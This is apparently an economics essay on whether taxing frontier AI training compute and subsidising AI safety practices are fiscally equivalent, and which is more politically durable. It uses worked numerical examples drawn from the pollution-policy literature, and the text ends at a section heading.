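# Taxing frontier AI training or subsidising AI safety: when the two are fiscally equivalent, and which lasts politically

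## The two instruments and the claim about them

A government can discourage an activity by taxing it or by paying people to behave differently. Economists have compared these two approaches for about a century, mostly for pollution. A government that thinks the most capable AI models endanger people who have no part in building them now faces the same choice. It could tax the computing power used in training, or subsidise developers that take steps to make their models safer. Under some conditions the two policies give a developer the same reasons to act and leave the treasury no richer or poorer. Steve Randy Waldman, who writes the economics blog Interfluidity, argued in *Taxes vs subsidies, flows net and gross* (2021) that they would still fare very differently in politics.

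### External harm and two ways to put a price on it

The owner of a factory near a row of houses weighs wages and fuel against sales, but leaves out the harm its smoke does to the neighbours. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an introductory article for the International Monetary Fund, lists several such costs, including a worse life for the home owner near the smokestack, higher medical bills, and lost business for trades such as tourism. Economists call a cost that falls on third parties and isn't included in the product's price a negative externality, or external harm. Because the owner ignores part of the cost, the factory makes more goods, and more smoke, than it would if the owner had to bear all of it.

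Arthur Pigou, the British economist after whom the tax is named, used factory smoke as an example in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Conversable Economist's *pigouvian taxes and bounties* (2017) reprints the passage, which mentions damaged buildings, extra laundry and the lamps that people had to light in smoky towns. Pigou wrote that industrialists consider the private product of their operations and not the social one. He proposed "bounties and taxes" as remedies.

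Suppose one more tonne of a factory's smoke does $30 of damage to the neighbours. That $30 is the marginal external damage, and a Pigouvian tax charges the factory the same amount for each tonne. The owner will then emit only the tonnes worth more than $30 to the business. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, adds two refinements. The tax falls on the pollutant and not on the factory's output, because a tax on output gives the owner no reason to find a cleaner way of making the same goods. And since each further tonne does more damage as the air gets dirtier, the right rate is the marginal damage at the level of pollution where the benefit of one more tonne equals its full cost to society.

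The government could instead pay the factory $30 for every tonne it cuts its smoke below last year's total. Last year's total is then the baseline, and the subsidy is a reduction payment. An owner who emits one more tonne loses $30 of subsidy instead of paying $30 of tax, so the owner cuts the same tonnes as under the tax. However, in Fullerton's model the treasury collects money under the tax and pays it out under the subsidy, which raises the firm's profits.

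The direction of payment implies who holds the rights. Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that a polluter and its victims could in principle strike a bargain without any tax. They would settle on the same amount of pollution whether the victims owned a right to clean air or the polluter owned a right to smoke, and only the payer would differ. Such bargains work between a few parties who can find each other and enforce a contract, but they break down with thousands of households, and the government steps in. A tax then implies that the air belongs to the neighbours, while a payment for reducing pollution implies that it is the factory's to sell. People who reject the implied assignment of rights have a reason to oppose the policy even if its financial terms suit them.

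### From smoke to frontier AI

In the tax proposals, the AI counterpart of smoke is frontier training compute, the computation that developers use to train the most capable models. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Compute does not hurt anyone by itself. The case for taxing it is that models trained with more of it can do more, and therefore more harm. That link is looser than the one between smoke and damage to a neighbour's lungs.

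Those who want government action allege several kinds of harm to third parties. A system might fail by accident where people rely on it. Someone might misuse a model to break into computer networks or get help with a weapon. Developers might also lose control of an AI system, which would then pursue ends they did not intend and could not stop or correct. Experts disagree widely about the probability and size of these harms, especially loss of control, and there is no agreed figure for the marginal external damage of a FLOP. If bargaining fails for a smoky town, it has no realistic chance here, since the potential victims include people all over the world who will never meet a developer.

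Training also has external benefits. Helbling gives research and development as the standard case of a positive externality, because discoveries help people who did not pay for them, and the usual advice is to subsidise it. Conversable Economist points out that some people want bounties for innovation for this reason, while others want limits on robots to protect workers, and that a government doing both at once would be nearly incoherent. A correct tax on frontier compute would have to reflect the harm minus the benefits to outsiders, and people who are hopeful about AI might put that figure at zero or below.

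Safety practices are verifiable steps that lower the expected harm of a model, such as evaluation by outside experts, security against theft of the model, and monitoring of how people use it. A safety subsidy is money, or another benefit, that a government gives a developer on condition that it adopts these practices. Unlike a reduction payment, which pays a developer to train with less compute, a safety subsidy lets the developer use as much compute as it likes. A reduction payment can therefore match a compute tax FLOP for FLOP, but a safety subsidy can match it only in the amount of harm prevented, which is much harder to measure than compute.

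Waldman himself seems to prefer paying for practices. In an undated social media post, he wrote that people are better at organising to do things than at organising to refrain from them, and advised looking for an alternative action to reward.

### Waldman's argument

*Taxes vs subsidies* was posted on Interfluidity in the first days of June 2021. It answers an objection to Waldman's slightly earlier post, *Market dirigisme* (2021), which proposed that a central government should openly pay the general public for the changes in behaviour it wants. His model was Ohio, which was then entering people who accepted a COVID-19 vaccine in million-dollar lotteries, at an expected cost of a few dollars per person. He suggested also paying residents of places that allowed denser housing. A reader, Peter Dorman, replied that a state with many objectives could not afford to bribe everyone and would need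 taxes as well.

Waldman first replies that people generally do not mind an offer, since they can ignore it if the price is too low, but they object loudly to a penalty and organise against it. He calls a tax "meaner and more contentious", though it may look cheaper to the treasury.

He argues that people who pay a selective tax, one on a particular kind of conduct, understand that they are being punished, or at least made to compensate society for doing wrong. They don't see general taxes on broad bases such as income, property or sales as a judgment on how they live. From this he concludes that a Pigouvian tax can last only with "a strong consensus among the influence-weighted citizenry" that the conduct is bad. Moral consensus here means wide agreement, among people with political influence, that those who do the activity are doing wrong. Knowing that the activity has social costs is not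 enough, since a commuter may accept the science on exhaust fumes and still see nothing shameful in driving to work.

Waldman thinks alcohol taxes are probably safe, because most people, including drinkers, half believe that drinking is a vice. He thinks taxes on petrol and carbon are not safe, because driving to the grocery store is not a vice and many Americans see rural life, with its long drives, as a virtue. A soda tax might pass in a city whose influential residents look down on frequent soda drinkers. By contrast, Waldman did not feel judged for not buying a Tesla, although he would probably have received public money if he had. He voted for San Francisco's proposed soda tax and favours a carbon tax with the revenue refunded, but he does not expect large groups of voters to put up with being singled out.

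In the Conversable Economist passages, Pigou cites two of these examples, the special taxes on alcohol and Britain's petrol duty, as existing uses of the principle. Britain taxed motorists without judging motoring to be immoral. But it spent the proceeds on roads, so drivers could see the duty as a fee for a service, which implies no wrongdoing. Whether the petrol duty counts against Waldman depends on how much of a tax's moral meaning the use of its revenue can remove.

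He then argues that subsidies cost less than they appear to because they are transfers, which move money between people and use up little labour or material. Where a government does face a hard limit on spending, it can raise general taxes to make room. Conditional subsidies and higher general taxes can then produce the same net flows as a tax on those who do not behave as the government wishes. He opposes tying each subsidy to its own matching tax, which he calls a very bad style of policy, and would instead offset subsidies with taxes across the budget as a whole.

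Gross flows are all the payments made and received, and net flows are what remains after offsetting them. Waldman explains why the difference matters by comparing a universal basic income, which pays everyone, with a negative income tax, which pays only people on low incomes. With a basic income of $10,000, a high earner who owes $30,000 in tax pays $20,000 on net. Under a negative income tax, the government could bill her $20,000 and send $10,000 to someone with no income, leaving both with the same money as under the basic income. Waldman thinks the public would still see the basic income as a benefit that everyone receives and funds according to their means, and the negative income tax as the rich paying for the poor. He thinks these perceptions affect whether a policy survives. For the same reason, he calls a general tax combined with an attractive offer "an entirely different social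 animal" from a tax on conduct.

In his next post, *Name the solution*, also in the June archive, Waldman extends the thought to campaigning. He argues that denouncing people hardens them, and that lasting change comes from winning over opponents until few remain. He credits the success of gay marriage in the United States to a campaign for a solution that people could accept without admitting they had been wrong. If he is right, condemnation that might build a moral consensus for a compute tax could also drive away the people whose agreement that consensus requires.

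Readers of the original post also raised objections. One, signing as Bolt, asked what the subsidy equivalent of a soda tax would be, and whether it would mean subsidising diet soda. Bolt argued that when a specific thing is harmful and has many substitutes, taxing it makes more sense than subsidising every alternative, and spares the government from picking winners. Another, signing as N, complained that rewards are the easy part of governing and asked for evidence that they suffice. The post offers little beyond the vaccine lotteries, which Waldman described as seemingly effective while they were still running.

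### From citizens to companies

Waldman writes about what citizens drink, how they travel and which local policies they vote for. His post does not apply the argument to frontier AI developers, which are a few large companies, and some of it transfers badly. He argues that subsidies are affordable partly because most voters are far from rich, so small sums change their behaviour. He contrasts them with wealthy people who control scarce resources or capabilities and whose behaviour costs a great deal to change, and AI developers look much more like this second group.

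Whether the tax would last politically is harder to predict. Waldman's warning concerns "large, enfranchised publics", so a tax on a handful of companies might survive without any moral consensus. But he weights people by influence, and a company with lobbyists and many customers may have more influence than its headcount suggests. Pigou feared that public authorities would bend to sectional pressure and that a loud, organised minority could outvote everyone else. The tax may also affect customers, since in Fullerton's model a pollution tax raises prices and buyers bear the loss. Customers who see a compute tax as a charge on tools they use every day could start to resemble Waldman's commuters.

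An AI developer that answers to its investors could take a safety subsidy and adopt the required practice only on paper. Waldman opposed paying local governments to relax their zoning for a similar reason. He argued that officials who answer to local homeowners would take the grant, abolish the rule and invent new procedures to block building. The word "verifiable" is therefore important in the definition of a safety subsidy.

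### An economic half and a political half

The claim has two halves, and either could be true without the other. The economic half is that for any Pigouvian tax there is a subsidy, balanced by general taxes, that gives the same incentives and the same net flows. Evidence that firms respond differently to a charge and to an equal payment would count against it. So would evidence that raising the extra general taxes does serious damage, or that the payments attract new entrants or reward firms for inflating their baselines. "Net flows" is also ambiguous, because a treasury can break even while particular people gain or lose. If general taxpayers fund a payment to a developer, the budget may balance as it would under a tax, but the developer's owners are richer and the taxpayers poorer. Waldman's equivalence is strict only if the general taxes take back from each person whatever they gain from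 the subsidy relative to the tax it replaces.

The political half of the claim concerns political durability, which means how long a measure stays in force, and at what real rate, after governments and majorities change. The real rate matters because inflation erodes a tax fixed in cash, so a legislature can let the tax shrink without voting to repeal it. Waldman makes moral consensus a necessary condition for a durable selective tax. A tax that kept its real value for decades while most influential people thought the taxed conduct perfectly respectable would therefore refute him. The repeal of a tax on something widely condemned would not, because he does not call moral consensus sufficient. His view of subsidies can be tested separately. If voters came to resent the recipients, or a new majority cancelled the payments to fund something else, that would show that freedom from moral judgement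 does not protect a subsidy for long.

Testing this claim against history raises two problems. First, if the only evidence of moral consensus is that the tax survived, no case can count against the claim. The evidence about attitudes therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as opinion polls or the arguments people made at the time. Second, people dislike losing money whether or not anyone is judging them. Waldman's opening observation, that offers please and penalties anger, would explain many repealed taxes without any reference to morality. History supports his thesis only if taxes on condemned conduct outlast taxes on respectable conduct that cost their payers about as much.

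## One developer's choice: a tax on compute against a payment for using less

A single developer is deciding how much compute to use in training next year. The figures are imaginary. Money is in millions of dollars, and a unit of compute is a large, fixed number of FLOP. The developer starts with its most valuable uses, so each further unit is worth less to it. If it already uses C units, one more is worth 100 − 2C. Each unit costs 20 to rent and causes 30 in harm to third parties.

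With no policy, the developer uses 40 units of compute, the point at which another unit is worth only the 20 it costs. Its total benefit is 2,400 and its compute bill is 800, leaving a surplus of 1,600. Third parties bear 1,200 of harm, so society as a whole is only 400 better off.

A tax of 30 on each unit raises the developer's cost per unit to 50, and it stops at 25 units. The government could instead set a baseline of 40 units and pay the developer 30 for each unit it stays below that. One more unit would then cost 20 in rent and 30 in lost subsidy, so the developer would again stop at 25.

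| | No policy | Tax of 30 a unit | Payment of 30 a unit below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Developer's surplus | 1,600 | 625 | 1,825 |
| Treasury | 0 | +750 | −450 |
| Harm to third parties | 1,200 | 750 | 750 |
| Society's net gain | 400 | 625 | 625 |

Under either policy, the developer gives up 15 units of compute that were worth 225 more to it than their rent. Third parties avoid 450 of harm, so society gains 225 overall.

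The treasury collects 750 under the tax and pays out 450 under the subsidy, a difference of 1,200, which is the rate of 30 times the baseline of 40. The subsidy pays 30 × (40 − C), or 1,200 − 30C, which is a grant of 1,200 combined with a tax of 30 on every unit. Lecture slides for MIT's *Government Regulation of Industry* contain the same algebra for a factory's emissions. The grant is a lump sum that stays the same however much compute the developer uses, so it doesn't affect how many units the developer chooses.

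The tax raises 750, which happens to equal the remaining harm, so the revenue could fully compensate the people who suffer it. However, Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, argue that a government should not compensate victims who can take steps to protect themselves. A hospital that expected full compensation for every AI-assisted break-in would have less reason to secure its network.

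### The baseline as a property right

The government could also charge 30 for each unit above a baseline and pay 30 for each unit below it. The developer would use 25 units whatever the baseline. With a baseline of zero, this policy is the same as the tax, and with a baseline of 40, it costs the treasury the same 450 as the payment. With a baseline of 25, no money changes hands. Each extra unit of baseline is worth another 30 to the developer, so by setting the baseline, the government in effect decides how much compute the developer has a right to use for free.

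Pigou implicitly assumed that the party who suffers has a right to be free of the harm, according to Essential Scholars (2023), while Coase held that it is not always clear who has the right. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, called the problem reciprocal, because stopping A from harming B harms A. In the example, comparing the two harms shows which side should give way, but not who should pay whom. Giving up the last 15 units would cost the developer 225 and spare third parties 450, so the developer should give way. Giving up the first 25 would cost it 1,375 and spare them only 750, so they should put up with the harm.

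MIT's slides illustrate a Coase bargain with a company that pollutes a river. The company could treat its waste for $100, or the citizens could purify the water for $300 or live with $500 of damage. The company treats its waste whichever side holds the legal right. If the citizens have a right to clean water, the company pays the $100 itself. If the company has a right to pollute, the citizens will offer it up to $300 and it will accept anything over $100, so an even split of the gain gives it $200. Oates and Baumol (1975) point out in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy* that having few polluters is not enough for such a bargain when there are many victims, so for frontier AI the government has to choose the baseline.

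People's views about the right baseline may depend on who was there first. In the chapter *Taxes versus subsidies* (1988), William Baumol and Wallace Oates compare a polluter who asks for a subsidy to a robber who wants his victims to pay for him to give up crime. They also consider a firm that built smoky factories far from any town and found houses all around them a few decades later. They suspect economists have made too much of such cases, but accept that fairness can sometimes favour the firm.

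If the payment is only an offer, with no charge for exceeding the baseline, the developer can refuse it. With a baseline of 30, cutting to 25 units would earn the developer 150 and cost it 225, so it would carry on using 40. It accepts only if the baseline is above 32.5. The government could set the baseline just above that figure and spend about 225 instead of 450, but it would need to know what compute is worth to the developer, who has an incentive to overstate it. Waldman likes offers because people can ignore them, but being able to refuse also limits how closely an offer can reproduce the effects of a tax.

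The government also has to set the baseline once and keep it fixed. If it reset the baseline each year to the previous year's use, one more unit this year would cost the developer 30 of subsidy now but earn it 30 more next year, so most of the incentive to cut use would disappear. Collinge and Oates (1982) make a similar point in *Efficiency in Pollution Control in the Short and Long Runs* about pollution permits that a government gives away. A firm's chance of receiving them must not depend on its current emissions, or firms will pollute strategically. Even with a fixed baseline, firms that expect the policy have a reason to inflate their use beforehand.

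### Who gains and who loses

Fullerton compares eight policies that all cut pollution to the same level. In his model, competition keeps firms' profits at zero both before and after a tax. Customers therefore receive the whole benefit of what the firms produce, and they bear the tax through higher prices. He presents the gains and losses as areas on a diagram. With the example's figures in place of those areas, each group's change from having no policy is:

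| Policy | Customers | Firms | Treasury | Third parties | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on compute | −975 | 0 | +750 | +450 | +225 |
| Payment for using less | −975 | +1,200 | −450 | +450 | +225 |
| Tradable permits, free to firms | −975 | +750 | 0 | +450 | +225 |
| Tradable permits, sold at auction | −975 | 0 | +750 | +450 | +225 |
| Cap on compute | −975 | +750 | 0 | +450 | +225 |
| Cap on compute and on prices | −225 | 0 | 0 | +450 | +225 |
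| Bargain, third parties hold the right | −975 | 0 | 0 | +1,200 | +225 |
| Bargain, firms hold the right | −975 | +750 to +1,200 | 0 | 0 to +450 | +225 |

In the example, a single developer keeps all the benefit of its compute, so the amounts in the first two columns both apply to it. It loses 975 under the tax and gains 225 under the payment.

Of that 975, only 225 is value lost through using less compute. The other 750 goes to the treasury. In practice too, such transfers can be far larger than the cost of the cuts. Collinge and Oates cite a RAND study of permits for certain halocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, which estimated that cutting emissions would cost about $110 million and buying the permits about $1,400 million. They thought the extra burden of an auction could easily make a permit scheme politically impossible, and suggested that the government could give the permits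 away instead.

A plain cap on compute benefits firms as much as free permits do, because scarcity lets them charge more and they pay nothing for the right to produce. Fullerton cites a finding that new cotton dust standards raised textile companies' share prices. He argues that such rules can unite environmentalists with industry, while the customers who lose are too scattered to resist. A comparison of the political prospects of taxes and subsidies therefore has to include regulation, since it costs the treasury nothing in this model and existing firms may welcome it. Limiting prices too would remove firms' gain, but customers would then want more than firms were allowed to supply. Fullerton warns that customers could waste the whole benefit on queuing or lobbying.

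These figures describe an economy that has finished adjusting. When a tax first takes effect, firms take a capital loss, sell equipment and lay off workers. Fullerton uses this to explain why an industry would oppose a tax that leaves its profits unchanged in the model.

The tax and the auctioned permits have identical rows only because the government knows what compute is worth to the developer. Suppose the developer's marginal benefit is actually 120 − 2C. It would then use 35 units under the tax, but still only 25 under the permits. If every unit does 30 of harm, 35 is the right number and the permits are too strict. If harm rises steeply beyond 25 units, the permits are safer. Fullerton takes the general rule from the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed in 1974 that a government should fix the quantity when marginal harm rises faster than the marginal cost of cutting back, and fix the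 price when it rises more slowly. People who fear a catastrophe above some level of compute therefore have a reason to prefer a limit to either a tax or a payment.

### Which firms enter

The comparison so far assumes that the developer is already in business. A firm will train frontier models only if its surplus covers its fixed costs, such as a research team and training data, which are the same however much compute it uses. The developer's surplus is 625 under the tax, 1,600 with no policy and 1,825 under the payment.

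Under the tax, a developer enters if its fixed costs are below 625. This is the right limit because society's gain from a developer's work, before fixed costs, is also 625. The two figures are equal because the developer's tax bill equals the harm it does.

Now suppose that newcomers also receive a baseline of 40, on condition that they train models. A firm with fixed costs of 1,000 would enter and make a profit of 825. But the treasury would pay it 450 and third parties would suffer 750 of harm, so society would lose 375. Society loses from every entrant with fixed costs between 625 and 1,825. Of these, firms with fixed costs below 1,600 would have entered without any policy, and the payment does not keep them out. Those between 1,600 and 1,825 enter because of the payment.

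Suppose ten incumbents use 400 units in total with no policy, and the payment reduces this to 250. If seven firms with fixed costs of 1,700 then enter and use 25 units each, total use rises to 425. The treasury would pay 7,650 a year for a policy that increased the harm from 12,000 to 12,750. Each incumbent cuts 15 units and each entrant adds 25, so three entrants cancel the cuts of five incumbents. This calculation holds prices fixed, although entry would change them.

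According to MIT's slides, the problem arises because a firm gets the lump sum only if it produces something. The same condition keeps unprofitable firms going. Without it, though, a company with no intention of training a model could claim a baseline of 40, use no compute and collect 1,200.

A uniform cap has a milder version of this fault. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, showed that when each firm's cap is set at the right amount for a single firm, too many firms enter and total pollution is too high. In the example, a developer with a cap of 25 units pays nothing for the harm it does and has a surplus of 1,375, so firms would enter even with fixed costs more than twice the correct limit.

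### When a subsidy increases the total

Robert Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* (1992), credits Baumol and Oates as the first to recognise that a subsidy can reduce each firm's emissions yet raise the industry's total. They gave a mathematical proof, which they attributed to Eytan Sheshinski, but no worked examples.

Kohn explains the result with an industry in which every unit of output causes the same pollution and no cleaner method exists. Before the subsidy, competition keeps the price just high enough for firms to cover their costs. With the subsidy, each firm produces less but makes a profit, so new firms enter until profits return to zero. The price must then be lower than at the start, because at a higher price a firm could refuse the subsidy, produce more and make a profit. Kohn takes this argument from Mestelman's *Corrective Production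 Subsidies in an Increasing Cost Industry* (1981). Customers buy more at the lower price, so total output rises, and pollution rises with it.

The outcome is less certain if these assumptions change. Kohn reports that Mestelman simulated a two-good economy in which pollution from making one good hampers production of the other, and found that a subsidy could raise or lower total emissions. Emissions could fall if firms polluted less per unit of output as they shrank, or if the new firms drove up the cost of scarce managers. Kohn's own model adds a third possibility, that firms install equipment to clean up their emissions.

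In frontier AI, chips and experienced researchers could be scarce in the way managers are in Mestelman's model. In the example, if new developers pushed the rent of compute from 20 to 26, a firm with fixed costs of 1,700 would no longer cover them. How much entry a payment caused would then depend on how quickly chip makers could expand supply. The developer in the example can only cut its compute. Including safety practices would give it a second option, like the clean-up equipment in Kohn's model.

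A tax affects the number of firms in the opposite way. Kohn (1985), in *A General Equilibrium Analysis of the Optimal Number of Firms*, works through a numerical economy in which a Pigouvian tax reduces the number of polluting firms from about 173 to 128. The remaining firms are about 15 per cent larger, so the industry's fall in output, also about 15 per cent, comes entirely from firms leaving. A subsidy that kept those firms in business would have prevented this fall.

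Economists knew about this weakness but kept studying subsidies, partly for political reasons. Kohn quotes Oates's remark that polluters will be far more receptive to help with the costs of control than to measures that place the burden on them. He also quotes Mestelman (1982), who suggests in *Production externalities and corrective subsidies* that a subsidy may be a second-best choice where a tax is not politically viable. Oates and Mestelman reached part of Waldman's conclusion decades before him, but Oates's argument relies only on firms preferring to receive money, not on moral judgment.

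### Paying only the incumbents

One remedy is to pay only the developers that were operating when the policy began. Fullerton's payment has this restriction, which lets his firms make profits of 1,200 despite competition. But a newcomer that received no payment and owed no tax would use 40 units, and firms with fixed costs of up to 1,600 would enter. To match the tax, the government would also have to charge newcomers 30 a unit, or make them buy part of an incumbent's baseline at that price.

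Incumbents would also have to keep their 1,200 if they stopped training models. Otherwise a developer with fixed costs of 1,000 would stay in business just to collect it. Fullerton notes that tradable permits avoid this problem because a firm that closes can sell the permits it received for free. A government that pays developers directly would have to defend paying a company that no longer trains anything.

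The treasury could also pay every developer and charge each one a fixed annual fee of 1,200. The payment would then have the same effect on entry as the tax and leave the treasury with the same money. This scheme requires setting both a rate per unit and a lump sum, while the tax requires only a rate. Nault (1996), in *Equivalence of Taxes and Subsidies in the Control of Production Externalities*, reaches a related result for firms with technology of different ages. Under conditions Nault considers reasonable, a subsidy per unit and a lump-sum subsidy can together achieve the same two objectives as taxes per unit. But an annual fee would remove much of the payment's political appeal, since a developer using 25 units would receive 450 and owe 1,200.

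Paying only incumbents also weakens competition. Fullerton points out that antitrust policy usually stops firms from agreeing to cut production and raise prices, whereas this policy pays them to do it. He compares it to programmes that raise crop prices by paying farmers not to produce. In theory, a lump sum doesn't change how an incumbent competes, because the firm keeps the money whatever it does. But newcomers may find it hard to borrow, and an incumbent with an extra 1,200 could outbid them for researchers.

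### Where developers are few

The example of ten incumbents and seven entrants fits frontier AI poorly, because frontier AI has only a few large developers. High fixed costs keep most companies out, so a payment might attract no entrants. But with fewer incumbents, it also takes fewer entrants to push total compute above its level with no policy. Three developers use 120 units in total with no policy and 75 under the payment, and two entrants would raise that total to 125. Entrants would probably be wealthy technology companies, or developers of slightly smaller models that could expand enough to qualify for a baseline.

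The tax can also distort entry when a developer is large. Spulber proves that a tax leads to the right number of firms when each firm is too small to affect the marginal harm. Collinge and Oates examine a single polluter whose emissions do more harm per unit as they increase. Suppose the harm from one more unit of compute starts at zero and rises steadily to 30 at 25 units. The developer should still use 25 units, but the total harm is only 375, while a flat tax of 30 per unit still costs the developer 750. A developer with fixed costs of 800 would close, although society would gain 200 if it stayed open.

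The government could correct this by refunding 375, which is worth the same as a baseline of 12.5 units. The best baseline here is between 0 (a pure tax) and 40 (a full payment). Collinge and Oates doubt that such refunds would appeal much to policymakers. They propose permits whose rents rise in step with the harm, so that a lone polluter's total bill equals the damage it does. If marginal harm instead falls as compute increases, a flat tax lets in too many firms.

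Large developers may also have market power. Martín-Herrán and Rubio write that when a polluting industry has few firms, their power to keep prices high leads them to produce too little, while ignoring the harm to others leads them to produce too much. If market power is the bigger problem, the best policy is a subsidy for production. In the example, suppose customers value another unit of compute at 15 more than the developer can earn from it. The right tax is then 15 instead of 30, and the developer should use 32.5 units. Barring newcomers to stop them from claiming the payment could widen the gap between what customers value and what the developer earns.

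## Paying for safety out of general taxes

A flat tax on a group of companies, combined with a subsidy for those that behave well, can leave every company with the same money as a tax on those that behave badly. Suppose ten developers each pay the government 300, and the government pays 300 to each one that adopts a set of safety practices. If six adopt them, those six get their 300 back and the other four are each 300 worse off. The treasury collects 3,000, pays out 1,800 and keeps 1,200. A tax of 300 on each developer that fails to adopt the practices would also raise 1,200, from the same four developers. The gross flows are 4,800 under the first policy and 1,200 under the second, but the net flows are the same. This works for any amount T, since a developer that complies pays T − T = 0 and one that doesn't comply pays T.

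In this case, the developers that could receive the subsidy also pay the general tax. If the 1,800 comes from the country's income tax instead, the six compliant developers are 300 richer each, the other four lose nothing, and taxpayers are 1,800 poorer. With the selective tax, the government could have cut income tax by 1,200, so taxpayers are 3,000 worse off under the subsidy than under the tax, or 300 for each of the ten developers. A developer still gains 300 by adopting the practices, so its incentive hasn't changed. But every developer, compliant or not, is 300 better off than under the selective tax. This is another lump sum, like the 1,200 difference between the reduction payment and the compute tax.

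The examples in Waldman's Interfluidity post come fairly close to meeting the condition. Most people who can accept a vaccine or live in a denser neighbourhood also pay income or sales tax, so as a group they fund their own rewards. The match is loose, because a high earner who refuses the offer pays more than a low earner who does the same. Frontier AI hardly meets the condition, because developers and their owners pay a tiny share of a country's general taxes, and other people would fund nearly all of the subsidy.

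### A developer that can also make its compute safer

Suppose the developer in the example can also adopt safety practices, which cost it 8 per unit of compute and cut the harm from each unit from 30 to 18. The practices are worth adopting on every unit, because they prevent 12 of harm at a cost of 8. The developer won't adopt them unprompted, since the benefit goes to third parties. With the practices, a unit of compute costs society 20 in rent, 8 in safety and 18 in harm, or 46 in all. The best amount of compute is then 27 units.

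| Policy | Compute | Safety practices | Harm | Treasury | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | No | 1,200 | 0 | 400 |
| Safety subsidy of 12 a unit | 42 | Yes | 756 | −504 | 504 |
| Flat compute tax of 30 | 25 | No | 750 | +750 | 625 |
| Levy of 30 with a rebate of 12 | 27 | Yes | 486 | +486 | 729 |

Under the safety subsidy, the developer pays 28 for a safe unit of compute and gets 12 back. Its cost per unit falls from 20 to 16, so it uses 42 units instead of 40. Under the flat tax, it uses less compute but has no reason to make any of it safer, since it pays 30 whether or not it adopts the safety practices. Only the levy with a safety rebate, which charges 30 and returns 12 to a developer that adopts the practices, leads it both to use the right amount of compute and to make that compute safe.

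A government that looked only at harm would see almost no difference between the subsidy and the flat tax, at 756 and 750. But the subsidy reaches that figure wastefully. The developer's last 15 units, from 27 to 42, are worth 225 less than their full cost to society. Compared with having no policy, society gains 104 from the subsidy, 225 from the flat tax and 329 from the levy with rebate, which is the sum of the other two. (The sum is exact only because the value of compute falls in a straight line.)

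Income tax can easily cover the 504 that the subsidy costs. The budget then balances, but the developer still uses 42 units of compute, because the income tax other people pay doesn't depend on how much compute the developer uses. Taxing the developer wouldn't necessarily change this. A flat annual fee of 504 is a lump sum, so the developer would still use 42 units. The same is true of a tax on its profits, as long as it can deduct all its costs.

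### How the government pays for safety

The subsidy of 12 equals the harm avoided but is more than the practices cost. If the government paid just over 8, the developer would still adopt them. The developer would use about 40 units, and net social value would rise from 504 to about 560.

A fixed grant does better still. A developer that adopted the practices at its own expense would pay 28 a unit, use 36 units and have a surplus of 1,296, which is 304 less than with no policy. It would therefore accept a grant of slightly more than 304 in return for making all its compute safe. Net social value would then be 648, more than under the flat tax, because the developer pays for safety on every additional unit. A law requiring the practices would have the same effect on compute and safety without any payment, but the developer would bear the loss of 304.

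A government might instead pay a share of the cost. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a 25 per cent tax credit for frontier developers that invest in research on security and responsible development. If the practices in the example qualified, the credit would refund 2 of the 8 they cost per unit. The developer would adopt them only if safety were worth at least the remaining 6 a unit to it for other reasons.

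*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies therefore invest in safety themselves and will pay the provider more for a safer model. But the provider may still invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency, while it negotiates fees with each one separately and recovers only part of the gain.

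In this model, a subsidy's effect on safety depends on who receives it. The agencies add to the provider's safety training until safety reaches the level they want. If the government pays the provider to do more, the agencies do less, and total safety doesn't rise until the provider's work alone exceeds that level. While the agencies are still investing, only a subsidy to them increases safety. Tsoy also finds that fines increase safety but reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI, whereas subsidies increase both safety and profits but require public money. The regulator could recover part of that money by taxing the provider and the agencies, so that more of the cost would fall on those who benefit. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output but leaves out catastrophic risks, whose victims may have no dealings with the provider or its customers.

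### Taxing output and subsidising the clean alternative

A tax on expected harm itself would solve both of the developer's problems. It would charge 30 for an ordinary unit of compute and 18 for a safe one. But nobody can measure expected harm. Environmental economists have the same difficulty with litter and illegal dumping, and some recommend combining a tax and a subsidy on things the authorities can observe, which is known as a two-part instrument.

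In *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument*, Fullerton and Wolverton (1997) call the first part a presumptive tax because the government charges it as if all production were dirty or all goods became waste. The second part is a subsidy, which the government pays to the extent that producers use a cleaner method or consumers recycle. With a bottle deposit, for example, shoppers pay on every bottle and get the money back on the ones they return, so they are taxed only on the ones they throw away.

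Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, extend the idea to any kind of pollution and work out the correct rates. Suppose that one more unit of a dirty input does m of damage to third parties and adds b units of output, while one more unit of a clean input adds a units. The rates are:

- tax on each unit of output = m ÷ b
- subsidy for each unit of clean input = m × a ÷ b

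Suppose a tonne of dirty fuel adds two crates to a factory's output and does $30 of damage, while a tonne of clean fuel adds one crate. The government taxes output at $15 a crate and subsidises clean fuel at $15 a tonne. Burning another tonne of clean fuel adds $15 to the factory's tax bill and $15 to its subsidy, so the net charge is zero. Burning another tonne of dirty fuel adds $30 to the tax bill and nothing to the subsidy. That $30 equals the damage, so the factory faces the Pigouvian tax on dirty fuel even though the government has not measured its smoke.

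The treasury's net revenue is the same too. With ten tonnes of clean fuel and five of dirty, the factory makes 20 crates, pays $300 in tax and gets $150 back. The treasury keeps $150, the same amount a direct tax on the dirty fuel would have raised. This result assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Frontier AI fits that assumption poorly because it has large fixed costs.

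Fullerton and Wolverton explain why both parts are needed by separating two effects of a Pigouvian tax. The substitution effect is that firms pollute less per unit, and the output effect is that customers buy fewer units because the price rises. A subsidy for the clean input produces the substitution effect, but it also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more. The tax on output has to reverse this increase and then reduce demand further. In the developer example, the subsidy of 12 lowers harm per unit from 30 to 18 but raises compute from 40 to 42. Adding the levy of 30 brings compute down to 27.

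A reduction payment doesn't need a tax alongside it, because it already makes production more expensive at the margin, while a subsidy for clean inputs makes production cheaper. Waldman's advice to subsidise the behaviour you want covers both, although they have opposite effects on how much a firm produces.

### Putting the tax inside the income tax

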